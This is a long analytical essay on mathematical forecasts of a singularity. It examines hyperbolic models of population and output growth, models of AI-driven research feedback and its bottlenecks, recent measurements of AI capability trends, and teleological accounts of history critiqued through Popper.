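In a Malthusian economy where everyone is a potential inventor, m is one divided by land's share of production. If that share is a third, m is 3, and technology explodes if r is above a third. If it is a tenth, m is 10, and r only needs to be above a tenth.

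Technology could in principle accelerate without more researchers if each idea made later ones so much easier to find that β was negative. Kremer ruled this out. If population had no effect on invention, β would have to be about −3 to reproduce the population record. The doubling of technology after the Second World War would then have made it improve eight times as fast, which did not happen. On this evidence, acceleration needs a growing research effort, which for most of history meant a growing population.

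Kremer's fuller model also explains why the acceleration stopped. A population can grow only so fast, so technology eventually outpaces it and income per person rises. At high incomes people have fewer children (the demographic transition), and more technology no longer brings more researchers. The economy moves from the last row of the table to the middle one, and then to the first if population stops growing. The model does not predict when this will happen.

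### From population to output

Forecasters who want to keep a hyperbolic model despite the fall in birth rates can apply it to output instead of population. The physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette did this in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population, economic and financial indices* (2001). They found that world population and output both pointed to a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years. They expected an abrupt change of regime, like a phase change in a material, rather than infinite output. Because population growth had peaked around 1970, they thought the transition had already begun.

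Output followed a steeper curve than population. According to *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012), income per person above the subsistence level rose roughly in proportion to population between the year 1 and 1973, so total output rose roughly with the square of population. If population follows 1/(t* − t), output then follows 1/(t* − t)². Bellina and colleagues fit the same two exponents.

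The most careful work on output is by David Roodman, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. His *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) starts in 10,000 BC with 4 million people, each producing $400 a year in 1990 prices, for a total of $1.6 billion. The series ends in 2019 at $73.6 trillion. Roodman took the early population figures from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose figures Kremer also used, and most of the income figures from the economic historian Angus Maddison.

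Roodman's equation for the growth rate is, informally,

growth rate = sY^B + δ + random shock

Here Y is output, s scales the effect of reinvestment, and δ allows for depreciation. B measures how strongly the growth rate rises with output. Roodman estimated B at 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 per cent.

Roodman added randomness for several reasons. An event such as the Black Death changes the starting point for everything that follows, whereas ordinary curve fitting treats it as one point that misses the curve. His data are also very unevenly spaced, with 5,000 years between the first two points and nine between the last two, and a random process can handle such gaps consistently. He also hoped that randomness would make infinite output possible but not inevitable. However, starting from 2019, the fitted model puts the chance that output never becomes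 infinite at 1 in 10⁶⁹. The median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way.

That range assumes the equation is right and the data are suitable. In his technical paper, Roodman reports how the median date moves when he changes the data.

| Data | Median year of infinite value |
|---|---|
| Output from 10,000 BC, one figure per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 2047 |
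| The same, with the oldest figures cut by up to 63 per cent | 2050 |
| The same, with the oldest figures multiplied by up to 2.7 | 2043 |
| Output from 1 million BC, one figure per decade after 1950 | 2041 |
| Output from 1 million BC, yearly figures after 1950 | 2060 |
| Output from 10,000 BC, ending in 2000 | 2031 |
| De Long's output figures from 10,000 BC, ending in 2000 | 2022 |
| Population from 10,000 BC | 2175 |

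The most revealing row is the sixth, where Roodman's preferred fit to data up to 2000 gives a date of 2031. Adding the next 19 years of data makes the date 16 years later, so the forecast moved away almost as fast as time passed.

The projected date of the singularity moved later because growth was slower than the equation implies. Roodman's simplest fitted curve reaches $500 trillion in 2037 and $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046. It implies growth of more than 6 per cent a year in 2019 and about 8 per cent in 2025. In Roodman's own series, output doubled between 2000 and 2019, an average of 3.7 per cent a year, and the International Monetary Fund's estimates of growth for 2025 are a little over 3 per cent. A curve of the same shape that passed through 2025 at the actual growth rate would become infinite in the early 2080s.

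Roodman found the same weakness by fitting the model only to data before each date and then simulating forward. Actual output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90 per cent of the simulations, while every figure since 1990 was low by comparison. The model also performs poorly on deep prehistory. When he starts it in 1 million BC, it implies a 98 per cent chance that human output never takes off.

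Roodman thinks economic growth is naturally unstable when every input depends on output, and could lead to an explosion or a collapse. He does not forecast infinite output in 2047. In one of his simulations, the growing economy uses up natural resources, and output shoots up and then falls to zero. He also points out that standard models produce steady growth mainly because economists assume that technology or population grows at a steady rate. This is a fair reason not to treat 2 or 3 per cent growth as a law of nature, but it doesn't support any particular date for an explosion.

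### Guesswork and step changes

Ben Garfinkel's doubts about early growth rates apply here too, because the population figures behind them are largely guesses. He also argues that a few step changes, such as farming and the industrial revolution, may explain the record as well as a smooth hyperbola does. If each change had its own cause, forecasters have no single curve to extrapolate.

Kremer's table contains evidence for this view. In it, world population was 7 million in 4000 BC and grew by about 0.07 per cent a year over the next thousand years. In the first thousand years AD the population was at least 24 times as large, but it grew by only 0.04 per cent a year. If growth had been hyperbolic, the rate would have risen in proportion to the population. Kremer's fit is good over the whole period mainly because growth was so much faster in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries than before.

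The steps could also come from the guesswork. Kremer notes that McEvedy and Jones seem to have pictured history as bursts of growth after major inventions, followed by long pauses. This picture may have shaped their numbers where they had little evidence. The ancient figures are therefore weak evidence for either side.

Ancient output is even more uncertain. To fill the gaps between Maddison's estimates before 1500, Roodman assumes that income rose and fell with population. This makes income per person fall from $551 to $541 between 1300 and 1400, although historians think European incomes rose after the Black Death. In his tests, large errors in the oldest figures move the date by only three or four years. But each test shifts all the figures in the same direction, which preserves the curve's general shape, so the tests don't address Garfinkel's doubts about that shape.

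The industrial revolution is a better place to look for a step because the data are more reliable. Roodman's three high readings in a row suggest that growth did depart from its earlier pattern. *Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth* (2015) claims the opposite, because one divided by world output falls in a nearly straight line from the year 1000 to 1955. But that quantity gets very small as output grows, so even a large change in the nineteenth century would be hard to see on such a graph. Roodman's test is more convincing because it compares each figure with a forecast based on earlier data.

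### Harder ideas and fewer children

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues, 2020) measured how much research it takes to keep technology improving. Keeping up Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. They found that research productivity across the American economy halved about every 13 years. Growth continued because research effort grew fast enough to make up for it.

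Their estimate of β for the whole economy is 3.1. If λ is 1, r is about 0.32, and steady growth requires steadily rising research effort. If effort stopped rising while technology was improving by 1 per cent a year, that rate would halve in about 32 years.

Ideas becoming harder to find is not enough on its own to rule out hyperbolic growth, because research effort can rise even faster as long as output produces more researchers. Roodman adapted the calculation by Bloom and his colleagues to his own model, in which research uses a share of output, and got a β of 4. If natural resources contribute a tenth of production, β would have to reach 10 to stop the feedback, but with Kremer's figure of a third for land, the limit would be only 3. Whether a β of 4 is high enough therefore depends on how much fixed resources contribute to production.

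The fall in birth rates is a more serious problem because it means that more output no longer brings more researchers. Tom Davidson, a colleague of Roodman's, makes this the central issue in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*. He thinks the most plausible models are those in which ideas get harder to find. In these models, growth accelerates if more output leads to more people. Otherwise, the population must grow exponentially just to keep growth steady. The models therefore explain both the long acceleration and why growth in the richest countries has not accelerated since about 1880. Roodman's equation contains only output, so it cannot represent the loss of the link between output and population.

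Nordhaus's growth model, in which information can replace other inputs, implies that economists should see warning signs before a takeoff. These include faster productivity growth and a rising share of income going to capital, especially information technology. Most of his tests for these signs were negative, and the few trends in the right direction would take about a century to lead to a takeoff. Such tests can show that a takeoff has not begun, but they rely on past trends in substitution continuing, which a new kind of AI could change.

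### Machines as a new population

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, argues that AI could restore the link between output and labour. For most of the past 10,000 years, more output led to more labour, more capital and better technology. After the demographic transition, more output no longer led to more labour. But if machines could do everything workers do, including research, a richer economy could build more machines to do the work. Davidson defines explosive growth as more than 30 per cent a year, about ten times the present rate.

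The idea production function shows why this might work. Suppose machines replace workers in both production and research, and fixed resources such as land contribute a share ρ of output. The number of machines can then rise with output as population once did, so m is 1/ρ and the condition for an explosion is

r > ρ

With r at 0.32, the economy easily meets the condition if ρ is a tenth but narrowly misses it if ρ is a third. Hanson pointed out that machines can also multiply much faster than people. AI developers hope for a narrower feedback, in which software improves itself on a fixed stock of computers. In that case m is only 1, so r must be above 1.

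In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu weighed nine objections to this argument, including regulation, slow automation and physical bottlenecks. They thought most of the objections were unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that explosive growth is plausible if AI can replace human labour broadly, but that nobody should be highly confident of it.

This argument does not depend on Roodman's curve. The historical record gives some support to one of its steps, that growth accelerates when output can produce more researchers, but it doesn't show whether or when machines will be able to replace researchers. If machines replaced researchers in 2047, Roodman's date would be right by luck, because his curve assumes that the feedback never stopped. Davidson reports that Roodman's model gives a 50 per cent chance of 30 per cent growth by 2043. A forecaster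 who relies on automation should replace that figure with an estimate based on the progress of AI.

### Bottlenecks

Much recent economic work asks what happens when machines can do many tasks but not all. Charles Jones's argument about weak links, from 2026, can be put into numbers. Suppose that tasks complement one another, so that plenty of one makes up poorly for a shortage of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, and a value of one half represents fairly strong complements. If machines then perform a share s of all tasks in unlimited quantities at no cost, and people continue as before in the rest, output is multiplied by

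1/(1 − s)

If the displaced workers all move into the remaining tasks, the multiple is 1/(1 − s)².

| Share of tasks automated | Output if workers stay put | Output if displaced workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 1.02 times | 1.04 times |
| 10 per cent | 1.11 times | 1.23 times |
| 50 per cent | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90 per cent | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99 per cent | 100 times | 10,000 times |

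Growth of 30 per cent a year for ten years multiplies output by almost 14. On these assumptions, and with no other source of growth, machines would have to automate 93 per cent of tasks in that decade, or 73 per cent if every displaced worker moved to the remaining ones. The same limit applies to research, where an AI that writes code instantly still has to wait for an experiment that takes a month.

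Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) describes what happens if the bottlenecks eventually disappear. In his model, computers can do all economically valuable work, given enough computing power. As computing power expands, the economy automates all the work that would otherwise hold back growth and leaves some nonessential work to people. Output then grows with the supply of computing power, so its growth rate depends on how fast the economy can build computers. Restrepo's conclusions are compatible with Jones's, because Jones focuses mainly on the transition and Restrepo on its end. Neither establishes how long the last few bottlenecks will take to disappear, which matters more for forecasting a date than anything in the ancient data.

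Moll and Imas's doubts about double-digit growth also concern the transition, and growth measured so far does not contradict them. *The Insecure Future of the World Economic Growth* (2015) found that world output growth slowed from about 3.2 per cent a year in 1980 to 2.7 per cent in 2014. Roodman's figures for recent decades are higher because he values output at local purchasing power, which gives more weight to fast-growing poor countries, but they do not show the acceleration his equation requires either.

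Ordinary growth today is good evidence against the old hyperbola, which predicts a rate of about 8 per cent by now. It is weaker evidence against a future takeoff driven by AI. If machines took over a tenth of all tasks in ten years, the table implies at most one or two extra percentage points of growth a year, and real machines would add less because they are neither free nor unlimited. A recession or a boom in one large country could hide much of that increase.

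## Models in which AI research speeds itself up

Using AI systems to improve AI software requires far fewer factories, mines and power stations than an economy in which machines build more machines. Models of this narrower feedback estimate how long a singularity would take to arrive after AI takes over AI research, often only a year or two. They don't use population figures or lists of milestones, and a forecaster who wants a calendar date still has to estimate when AI will take over the research.

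### Machine labour and Moore's law

The first worked version is by the American AI researcher Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. The computing power that a dollar buys was then doubling about every four years. Solomonoff attributed this to the work of computer scientists, and reasoned that if machines doubled the size of that community, the doubling time would halve to two years. His equations are

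dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = ac

Here c is the size of the research community, people and machines together, and x is the computing power per dollar. Both start at 1. R is the yearly spending on machines, scaled so that R = 1 buys the equivalent of the whole human community in a year at starting prices. The constant a is (ln 2)/4, which makes x double every four years while c stays at 1. Combining the two equations gives

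dc/dt = a(c² − 1)/2 + R

The c² term makes the growth hyperbolic, so c becomes infinite at a finite date for any positive R. This takes about 4.5 years if R is 1, 11 years if R is 0.1, and 21 years if R is 0.01. (The printed times are about a tenth of a year longer.) Cutting spending by a factor of 100 makes the wait less than five times as long.

Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of one human brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, which he used to represent the world's computer scientists, would have cost $100 billion in 1985 and $100 million in 2025. If $10 million a year is spent from 2025 on, R is 0.1 and the model reaches infinity in about 2036. He didn't expect infinity, which he called "a bit high", but he thought the community could grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

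Even that more modest claim relies on the steepest part of the curve. In his equation, the community reaches ten times its starting size only 14 months before the date when the curve becomes infinite, and a hundred times only six weeks before. Between those two points, about a year apart, computing power per dollar has to improve about a hundredfold, and every new machine has to start work as soon as someone pays for it. Without the feedback, the same spending would multiply the community by a little over four in 11 years. The forecast also assumes that someone has already found a general theory of problem solving, which Solomonoff thought could take anywhere from 1 to 50 years.

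The roboticist Hans Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, used knowledge, W, and computer speed, V. He assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies speed, so V = e^W. If people alone add knowledge at a steady rate, V grows exponentially, which is Moore's law. If computers also contribute in proportion to their speed, then

dW/dt = 1 + V, and therefore V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1)

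which becomes infinite at t = 0. Computers match the human contribution when V is 1, and that happens exactly one ordinary doubling time before the singularity. If Moore's law doubles speed every two years, computers do 1 per cent as much as people about 13 years before the end, 10 per cent about seven years before, and an equal amount two years before. For most of that time an observer would see an ordinary exponential.

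Moravec considered V = e^W, in which computing speed V rises exponentially with knowledge W, "surely too optimistic". A better sorting algorithm and a better circuit multiply each other's effects, but much new knowledge replaces old knowledge or dilutes it. He therefore tried weaker assumptions. If speed is only proportional to knowledge, knowledge grows exponentially. If the number of computers also rises in proportion to knowledge, total computing power rises as W², and knowledge again becomes infinite at a finite date. In his 2003 note, Moravec looked for the border between these two results. He started from dx/dt = x(1 + log x), which gives Kurzweil's double exponential, and found that squaring the bracket is enough to make x infinite at a finite date.

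### When AI supplies the labour

Most recent models start from the idea production function, in which research effort (with exponent λ) adds ideas while past progress (with exponent β) makes new ones harder to find. The technology, A, is now the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research a given amount of computing can do. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, research effort is proportional to A, and the equation becomes

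dA/dt = cA^(1 + ε), with ε = λ − β

The percentage growth rate is g = cA^ε. If ε is positive, this rate rises as A rises, while A^(−ε) falls by the same amount, εc, every month. It reaches zero, and A becomes infinite, after

T = 1/(εg)

where g is the growth rate at the start. The condition for a finite-time singularity is therefore that λ exceeds β, or equivalently that r = λ/β exceeds 1. Better software has to add to the research workforce faster than it uses up the easy ideas.

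Li and colleagues illustrate this with values from a September 2026 Cambridge working paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, who put λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, which makes ε 0.39. If efficiency initially grows fast enough to double in 4.5 months, g is 0.154 per month and T is just under 17 months.

A λ of 1.40 means doubling the research workforce more than doubles its output. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026), the Oxford researcher Toby Ord takes λ to be at most 1, to allow for duplicated work. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, ε would be slightly negative and there would be no singularity.

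Ord also points out that A measures efficiency, so the equation describes an explosion of labour, in which computers run ever more copies of a researcher whose intelligence stays the same. He regards this as a lower bound, since AI could also do research that makes it more intelligent, but nobody has yet modelled that properly.

### The time it takes to go round the loop

Ord objects mainly that these equations treat improvement as continuous. Each improvement takes effect only after a person or system has designed, trained and deployed a successor. He calls the time for one round of this process the generation time. If the generation time never falls below some positive minimum, only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period. Each round adds a finite amount to A, so A stays finite over that period, however large those amounts are.

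He proves that a singularity requires infinitely many rounds to take a finite total time and A to grow without limit over those rounds. Suppose round n takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. A grows very quickly per round, but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no limit, so there is no singularity. If round n instead takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A, the total time is finite and A reaches infinity. Solomonoff's idea also meets both conditions if each doubling of computer speed halves the time to the next.

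Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Some loops, such as an AI rewriting the software around its own model, take seconds, but they improve only a small part of the system and should soon stop producing gains. Training a new model takes months, and developing a new way to print chips can take decades.

A minimum round length prevents the singularity, as a numerical example shows. Suppose that each round doubles A, the first takes 12 months, and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. Infinitely many rounds then fit into 12/0.1, or 120, months, so the singularity comes after ten years. Now suppose that no round can take less than a month. The limit takes effect after 24 rounds, in month 110, and A then doubles every month. By month 120 it has doubled 33 times, to about nine billion times its starting value. This growth would still transform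 the world if A measured something important, but it is exponential and produces no singularity.

Li and colleagues reach a similar result in a different way, by assuming that new software joins the research workforce only after a fixed delay. Any delay, however short, removes the singularity from their equation. With a delay of three months and r at 1.386, the logarithm of A doubles about every 6.4 months, so A grows double exponentially. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) simulates the part of the delay that comes from experiments. Even a simulated researcher that always picked the best available hypothesis took about 95 times as long when each test took 100 times as long.

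Ord expects a real intelligence explosion to depart from the singular curve in stages. Growth is exponential while people do the research. The growth rate then rises as AI shortens the research loop, and growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate, once the loop can't get any shorter. Finally, growth levels off at a ceiling. The available training data, the type of chip or the type of algorithm may set that ceiling well below the limits of intelligence itself. Ord does not find this reassuring, because even a constant tenfold speed-up that left the shape of the curve unchanged would produce a decade's worth of AI progress each year.

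### A spread of dates

In *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (October 2026), Li and colleagues keep the continuous feedback equation but make progress arrive in separate ideas at random times. Each idea multiplies A by 1 + h, which shortens the average wait for the next one. As in the continuous model, a singularity is certain if r is above 1 and never happens otherwise, but this model gives a range of possible dates instead of a single date.

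Take the case in which every idea doubles A, so that h is 1. The average first wait is 4.5 months. Each later wait is on average 2^(−0.39), or 0.763, times the one before, so the average total is

4.5 × (1 + 0.763 + 0.763² + …) = 4.5/(1 − 0.763) ≈ 19 months

The waits are independent, so their variances add, and the standard deviation of the total is 4.5/√(1 − 0.763²), or about 7 months. Most of the spread comes from the first few ideas, because the later waits are too short to add much. The table gives results for other idea sizes at the same initial pace of progress.

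| Each idea raises A by | Average time to singularity | 90 per cent range | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 16.7 months | 15.5–17.9 months | Practically none |
| 10 per cent | 17.0 months | 13.4–21.0 months | 0.7 per cent |
| 100 per cent | 19.0 months | 9.7–31.9 months | 14 per cent |
| 900 per cent | 25.2 months | 6.9–57.0 months | 20 per cent |

The date is almost fixed if progress consists of many small ideas, because good and bad luck average out, but it could come much earlier or much later if progress depends on a few breakthroughs. Nobody knows which row is closest to real AI research. Li and colleagues admit that h has no direct counterpart in the data, and they present all these figures as illustrations of the model.

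As the singularity gets closer, the forecast's uncertainty shrinks in days but not as a share of the time remaining. If each idea produces one doubling, the time left always averages 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, with a 90 per cent range of about 2.1 to 7.1 times.

All of this assumes a known value of r, but r is uncertain. One estimate that Chan and colleagues cite has a 90 per cent range of 0.73 to 2.09. Li and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to that range, which gives a 74 per cent chance that r is above 1 and a 26 per cent chance that there is no singularity. When r is above 1, the median wait is 17 months, but 15 per cent of cases take more than five years and 7 per cent take more than ten. The average wait is infinite, because T is 1/(εg) and ε can be arbitrarily close to zero.

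### How long it takes to notice

An observer of AI research would want to know early whether it was accelerating or just growing at a steady exponential rate. Li and colleagues calculated how many ideas the observer must see to tell, with at most a 5 per cent chance of error either way. They made the task as easy as they could by assuming that the observer knows the initial pace, knows exactly how fast research would accelerate if it did, sees every idea arrive, and makes one decision at the end.

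Detecting the acceleration still takes many ideas, because the waits between them vary so much that one short wait could easily be luck. If each idea raises the logarithm of the arrival rate by ℓ, the k-th wait differs from the steady pattern by about kℓ on a log scale, and the evidence after n ideas grows roughly as ℓ²n³. The number of ideas needed is therefore proportional to ℓ^(−2/3). For small ℓ and a 5 per cent error, it is about 3.19 × ℓ^(−2/3).

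| Each idea raises A by | Ideas needed | Average time to decide | Average time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10 per cent | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| 100 per cent | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| 900 per cent | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

In the third row, A has grown 512-fold before the observer can be confident, and the next doubling should take 12 days instead of 4.5 months. An observer who didn't know the initial pace might need about 1.6 times as many ideas, though Li and colleagues have not proved this. Real observers also cannot count ideas reliably. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal AI model, in 372 groups of related results, and withdrew three manuscripts a day later because of a sign error. Different observers could count the remaining work as 719 ideas, 372 or far fewer.

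Ord's more basic reason for caution is that rising growth rates are not enough to show that a singularity is coming. If a measure of intelligence grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next, 30 per cent the month after, and so on, it would accelerate forever but stay finite at every date. Whether a curve becomes infinite depends on its entire future course, which no finite stretch of data can settle. He suggests that laboratories report their generation times, which would be more informative.

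### The measurements so far

The best-known series comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reproduces METR's chart from METR's data on 228 tasks, mostly in software, and puts GPT-4's horizon at 4 minutes.

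According to *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), METR fitted a line to the logarithms of the time horizons of 15 leading models and got an R² of 0.98. This exponential fit was substantially better than the straight line and the hyperbola that METR also tried. But it treats each horizon as an exact measurement when it is an estimate from a regression, so the R² makes the trend look more certain than it is.

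The trend has also become steeper. METR's table of January 2026 gave a doubling time for models' time horizons of about 196 days since 2019 and 89 days since 2024. A correction in March lowered the horizons of recent models by up to a fifth, and later readings put the doubling time at about four months. Either AI speeding up its own research or a single improvement in training methods could explain one such increase in pace. The next few doublings would help distinguish these explanations, but METR can't yet measure them because its longest tasks take a person 16 hours and the leading models have reached that limit.

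Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into one index, whose top score has risen steadily by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Chess ratings are logarithms of a player's strength, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in strength, and the same may be true of Epoch's points. If so, the index rules out the hyperbolas that reach infinity soonest, because a hyperbola's growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left before it reaches infinity. If the growth rate rose by less than a tenth in the two years to September 2026, the hyperbola must reach infinity at least 22 years after September 2024, in September 2046 or later.

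That calculation applies only to a feedback loop already running in 2024. AI seems to have hardly begun doing research by then, judging by the laboratories' own figures. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, as rated by Anthropic's own models. OpenAI reported that by mid-August its agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. Li and colleagues warn that running time is not the same as research labour, and that OpenAI's computing power also grew.

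Anthropic has not found a sustained doubling of its pace, which is what one would expect given its other figure, 26 per cent. If machines took over that share of complementary tasks at no cost, the formula for bottlenecks implies that output would rise to 1.35 times its original level, or 1.83 times if the displaced workers moved to the remaining tasks. Both figures are below 2, and real systems still need supervision. The absence of a doubling is therefore weak evidence about how strong the feedback will be when AI does most of the work.

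### Fitting a hyperbola to AI

*The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, an essay that fits hyperbolas to five measures of AI, arrives at a Tuesday in 2034. The date comes from the only measure that curves towards infinity, the number of research papers about emergence (the appearance of new abilities in larger models). Scores on a general knowledge test, the amount of text a dollar buys and the intervals between model releases all follow straight lines, so none of them would give a date. The essay acknowledges that the number of papers tracks human attention.

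If the interval between releases falls linearly to zero, the number of releases per day follows a hyperbola and becomes infinite when the interval reaches zero. The same data can therefore seem to contain a singularity when plotted as releases per day, but not when plotted as days per release.

Even with a single measure, the predicted date of the singularity depends heavily on the form of the curve. METR estimated a time horizon of 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Many curves of the form K/(t* − t)^k pass through both points, and each value of k gives a different date t* at which the horizon becomes infinite.

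| Curve through both points | Infinite horizon in | Horizon it implies for GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | April 2026 | 49 minutes |
| k = 2 | September 2026 | 21 minutes |
| k = 4 | Mid-2027 | 8 minutes |
| k = 7 | Autumn 2028 | 4 minutes |
| Exponential | Never | 38 seconds |

The first two dates have passed. The curve with k = 7 also matches GPT-4, but fitting three constants to three points is no evidence for the curve, and a single change of pace around 2024 would fit equally well. The predicted date is also sensitive to the data. If the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 were a fifth shorter, a curve through all three points would need a k of about 14, and the date would move to late 2032. The reason is that the solution in Moravec's 2003 note, (n/(n − t))^n, becomes infinite at t = n but approaches the ordinary exponential e^t as n grows. Data close to an exponential can therefore fit a singularity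 at almost any distant date.

A model with an infinite horizon would complete every task of the kind METR sets, however long, but it could still be poor at learning from experience or at having new ideas, since METR's tasks don't test for either. Ord compares the horizon to the engineering measure of average time between failures, which becomes infinite when a machine stops making mistakes.

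## Empirical trend or assumed direction of history

A historical trend continues only if something sustains it. In models of AI research, an observable feedback loop does this. Other forecasts are at least partly teleological, meaning they assume that history is heading toward a goal and explain events by that goal.

Many forecasts mix the two, so it helps to ask three things of each one:

- Does it name a cause that operates now?
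- Would its author accept some possible result as a failure?
- Did its author choose the data because they lead to the predicted end?

The population equation that von Foerster and his co-authors published in 1960 gave a wrong forecast, but it did not assume that history has a goal. They named a cause, cooperation between people. Their equation gave a population for every year, which could be checked against later counts. And nobody had compiled the old population estimates to support the equation's date of 2026.

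### History with a destination

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit priest and palaeontologist, wrote *The Phenomenon of Man* in the late 1930s. His Church superiors refused to let him publish it, and it came out in 1955, after his death. He started from a pattern he thought any scientist could see, in which matter forms atoms, then molecules, cells and animals with brains. He held that consciousness increases with complexity, and that humans had added a layer of thought around the planet, which he called the noosphere. He argued that people could no longer spread out, because the Earth is a sphere and its population was growing, and he expected their minds to converge on a single centre, the Omega Point.

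Teilhard argued that Omega must already exist, beyond space and time, and attract evolution towards itself. It could not simply be the sum of human minds at the end of the process. As a Christian, he identified Omega with Christ. The cause in his account therefore lies at the end of history, where nobody can examine it. He thought that science leaves out half the evidence when it ignores the inner side of things, but he offered no way to measure it. He also calculated no date whose passing could prove him wrong. Fisher and Severini cite the writer Megan O'Gieblyn, who finds strong resemblances between his ideas and those of the Singularity movement, and possibly a direct historical link.

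Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into six epochs, according to what carries information in each.

| Epoch | Main carrier of information |
|---|---|
| Physics and chemistry | Atomic structures |
| Biology | DNA |
| Brains | Patterns of nerve cells |
| Technology | Designs of hardware and software |
| Merger of technology and human intelligence | Technology that includes the methods of biology |
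| The universe wakes up | Matter and energy throughout the universe |

In Kurzweil's scheme, the Singularity begins with the fifth epoch. In the sixth, intelligence spreads from the Earth and reorganises matter everywhere for computation. Fisher and Severini note that he calls this sequence "the ultimate story of our world", finds in it the purpose of technological change, and describes the Singularity as humanity's "destiny". He calculates the date of 2045 from computing prices, without using any of this.

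The futurist John Smart compares the universe to an embryo. He distinguishes evolution, which is unpredictable and produces variety, from development, which reaches a similar end each time. For example, identical twins have different fingerprints, but both grow limbs, reach puberty and age on much the same schedule. Smart thinks the growth of intelligence is part of the universe's development. He draws on the physicist Lee Smolin's proposal that universes reproduce through black holes, which would allow a universe to inherit a life cycle as an animal does. In a 2012 paper, he suggested that advanced civilisations everywhere move to smaller, denser and more efficient forms of computing until they resemble black holes.

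This kind of goal does not need a mind. An embryo develops toward adulthood because natural selection shaped its ancestors. But biologists know how embryos develop because they have watched many of them, whereas people have observed only one universe, and only part of its history. Smart does propose a test. If his hypothesis is right, astronomers should detect faint radio signals from young civilisations that later fall silent, and no long-lasting beacons. A long-lasting beacon would count against the hypothesis, but silence would be consistent with both the hypothesis and a galaxy with no other civilisations.

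### Direction without purpose

A process can have a direction without having a purpose, as when rivers run downhill or stars turn hydrogen into heavier elements. Someone who finds that complexity has risen for billions of years may likewise be reporting a fact. Korotayev and LePoire make this kind of claim when they offer a very long trend as one explanation for today's rapid change. *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity* is even less teleological, because it presents the hyperbolic trend in complexity as unlikely to continue, just as population growth stopped following its own hyperbolic trend in the 1960s.

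Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, presents the Singularity as a continuation of evolution. Living things and technologies both reuse existing parts. When biologists activated a gene called *Eyeless* in the wing of a fruit fly, an eye-like structure with light-sensitive cells grew there. Evolution would not have to invent such an organ again, because a small change in regulation can redeploy a whole programme of development. Inventors similarly combine old devices into new ones, which then help researchers learn more. Erden calls this recursive improvement and expects a Singularity as its direct consequence.

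His evidence that the process has sped up is weaker. He dates the first cells to 3.5 to 4 billion years ago, complex cells to 2 to 2.5 billion, multicellular organisms to about 1 billion, vertebrates to about 500 million and the genus *Homo* to about 3 million. He considers the gaps between these steps comparable, if somewhat shortening, but sees acceleration because he thinks each step added more complexity than the last. Modis instead assumed that the steps were equally important and inferred acceleration from the shrinking gaps. Without an independent measure of complexity, similar dates can support either assumption.

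Erden also says that he uses "exponential" only conceptually, for any process that keeps accelerating through recursive improvement, and he sets aside whether growth eventually levels off. No growth figure could therefore contradict him. He makes a more testable claim about AI, arguing that present machine learning cannot drive a Singularity because neural networks lose old knowledge when they train on new tasks and cannot reuse what they have learned to build higher-level skills. That claim would be false if systems of the present type took over AI research and kept accelerating it.

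### Popper on trends and laws

The philosopher Karl Popper used the word "historicism" for the belief that history follows laws that let people predict its course. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains his distinction between a conditional prediction ("if X happens, Y will happen") and an unconditional prophecy ("Y will happen"). Astronomers can predict eclipses unconditionally because they combine laws with knowledge of present conditions, and because the solar system, unlike human society, is isolated, stable and repetitive.

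Unlike a law, which holds wherever its conditions are met, a trend describes what happened in one place over one period and lasts only as long as the conditions that produced it. In a passage reprinted in Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism*, Popper doubts that the accumulation of capital, a trend Marx described, would persist in a rapidly shrinking population. He advises anyone who believes in a trend to keep imagining conditions under which it would disappear. Von Foerster and his co-authors had imagined only one such condition for their population growth trend, deliberate birth control by society, and the trend ended mainly for other reasons.

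Popper also pointed out that the evolution of life, or of a society, happens only once. He wrote that we cannot foresee the butterfly by observing a single caterpillar, however carefully. This objection applies directly to Smart's account of the universe and to milestone lists that run from the first cell to the internet. It is a weaker objection to the economists' claim of a feedback between people and ideas, because Kremer could compare several regions that rising seas had separated.

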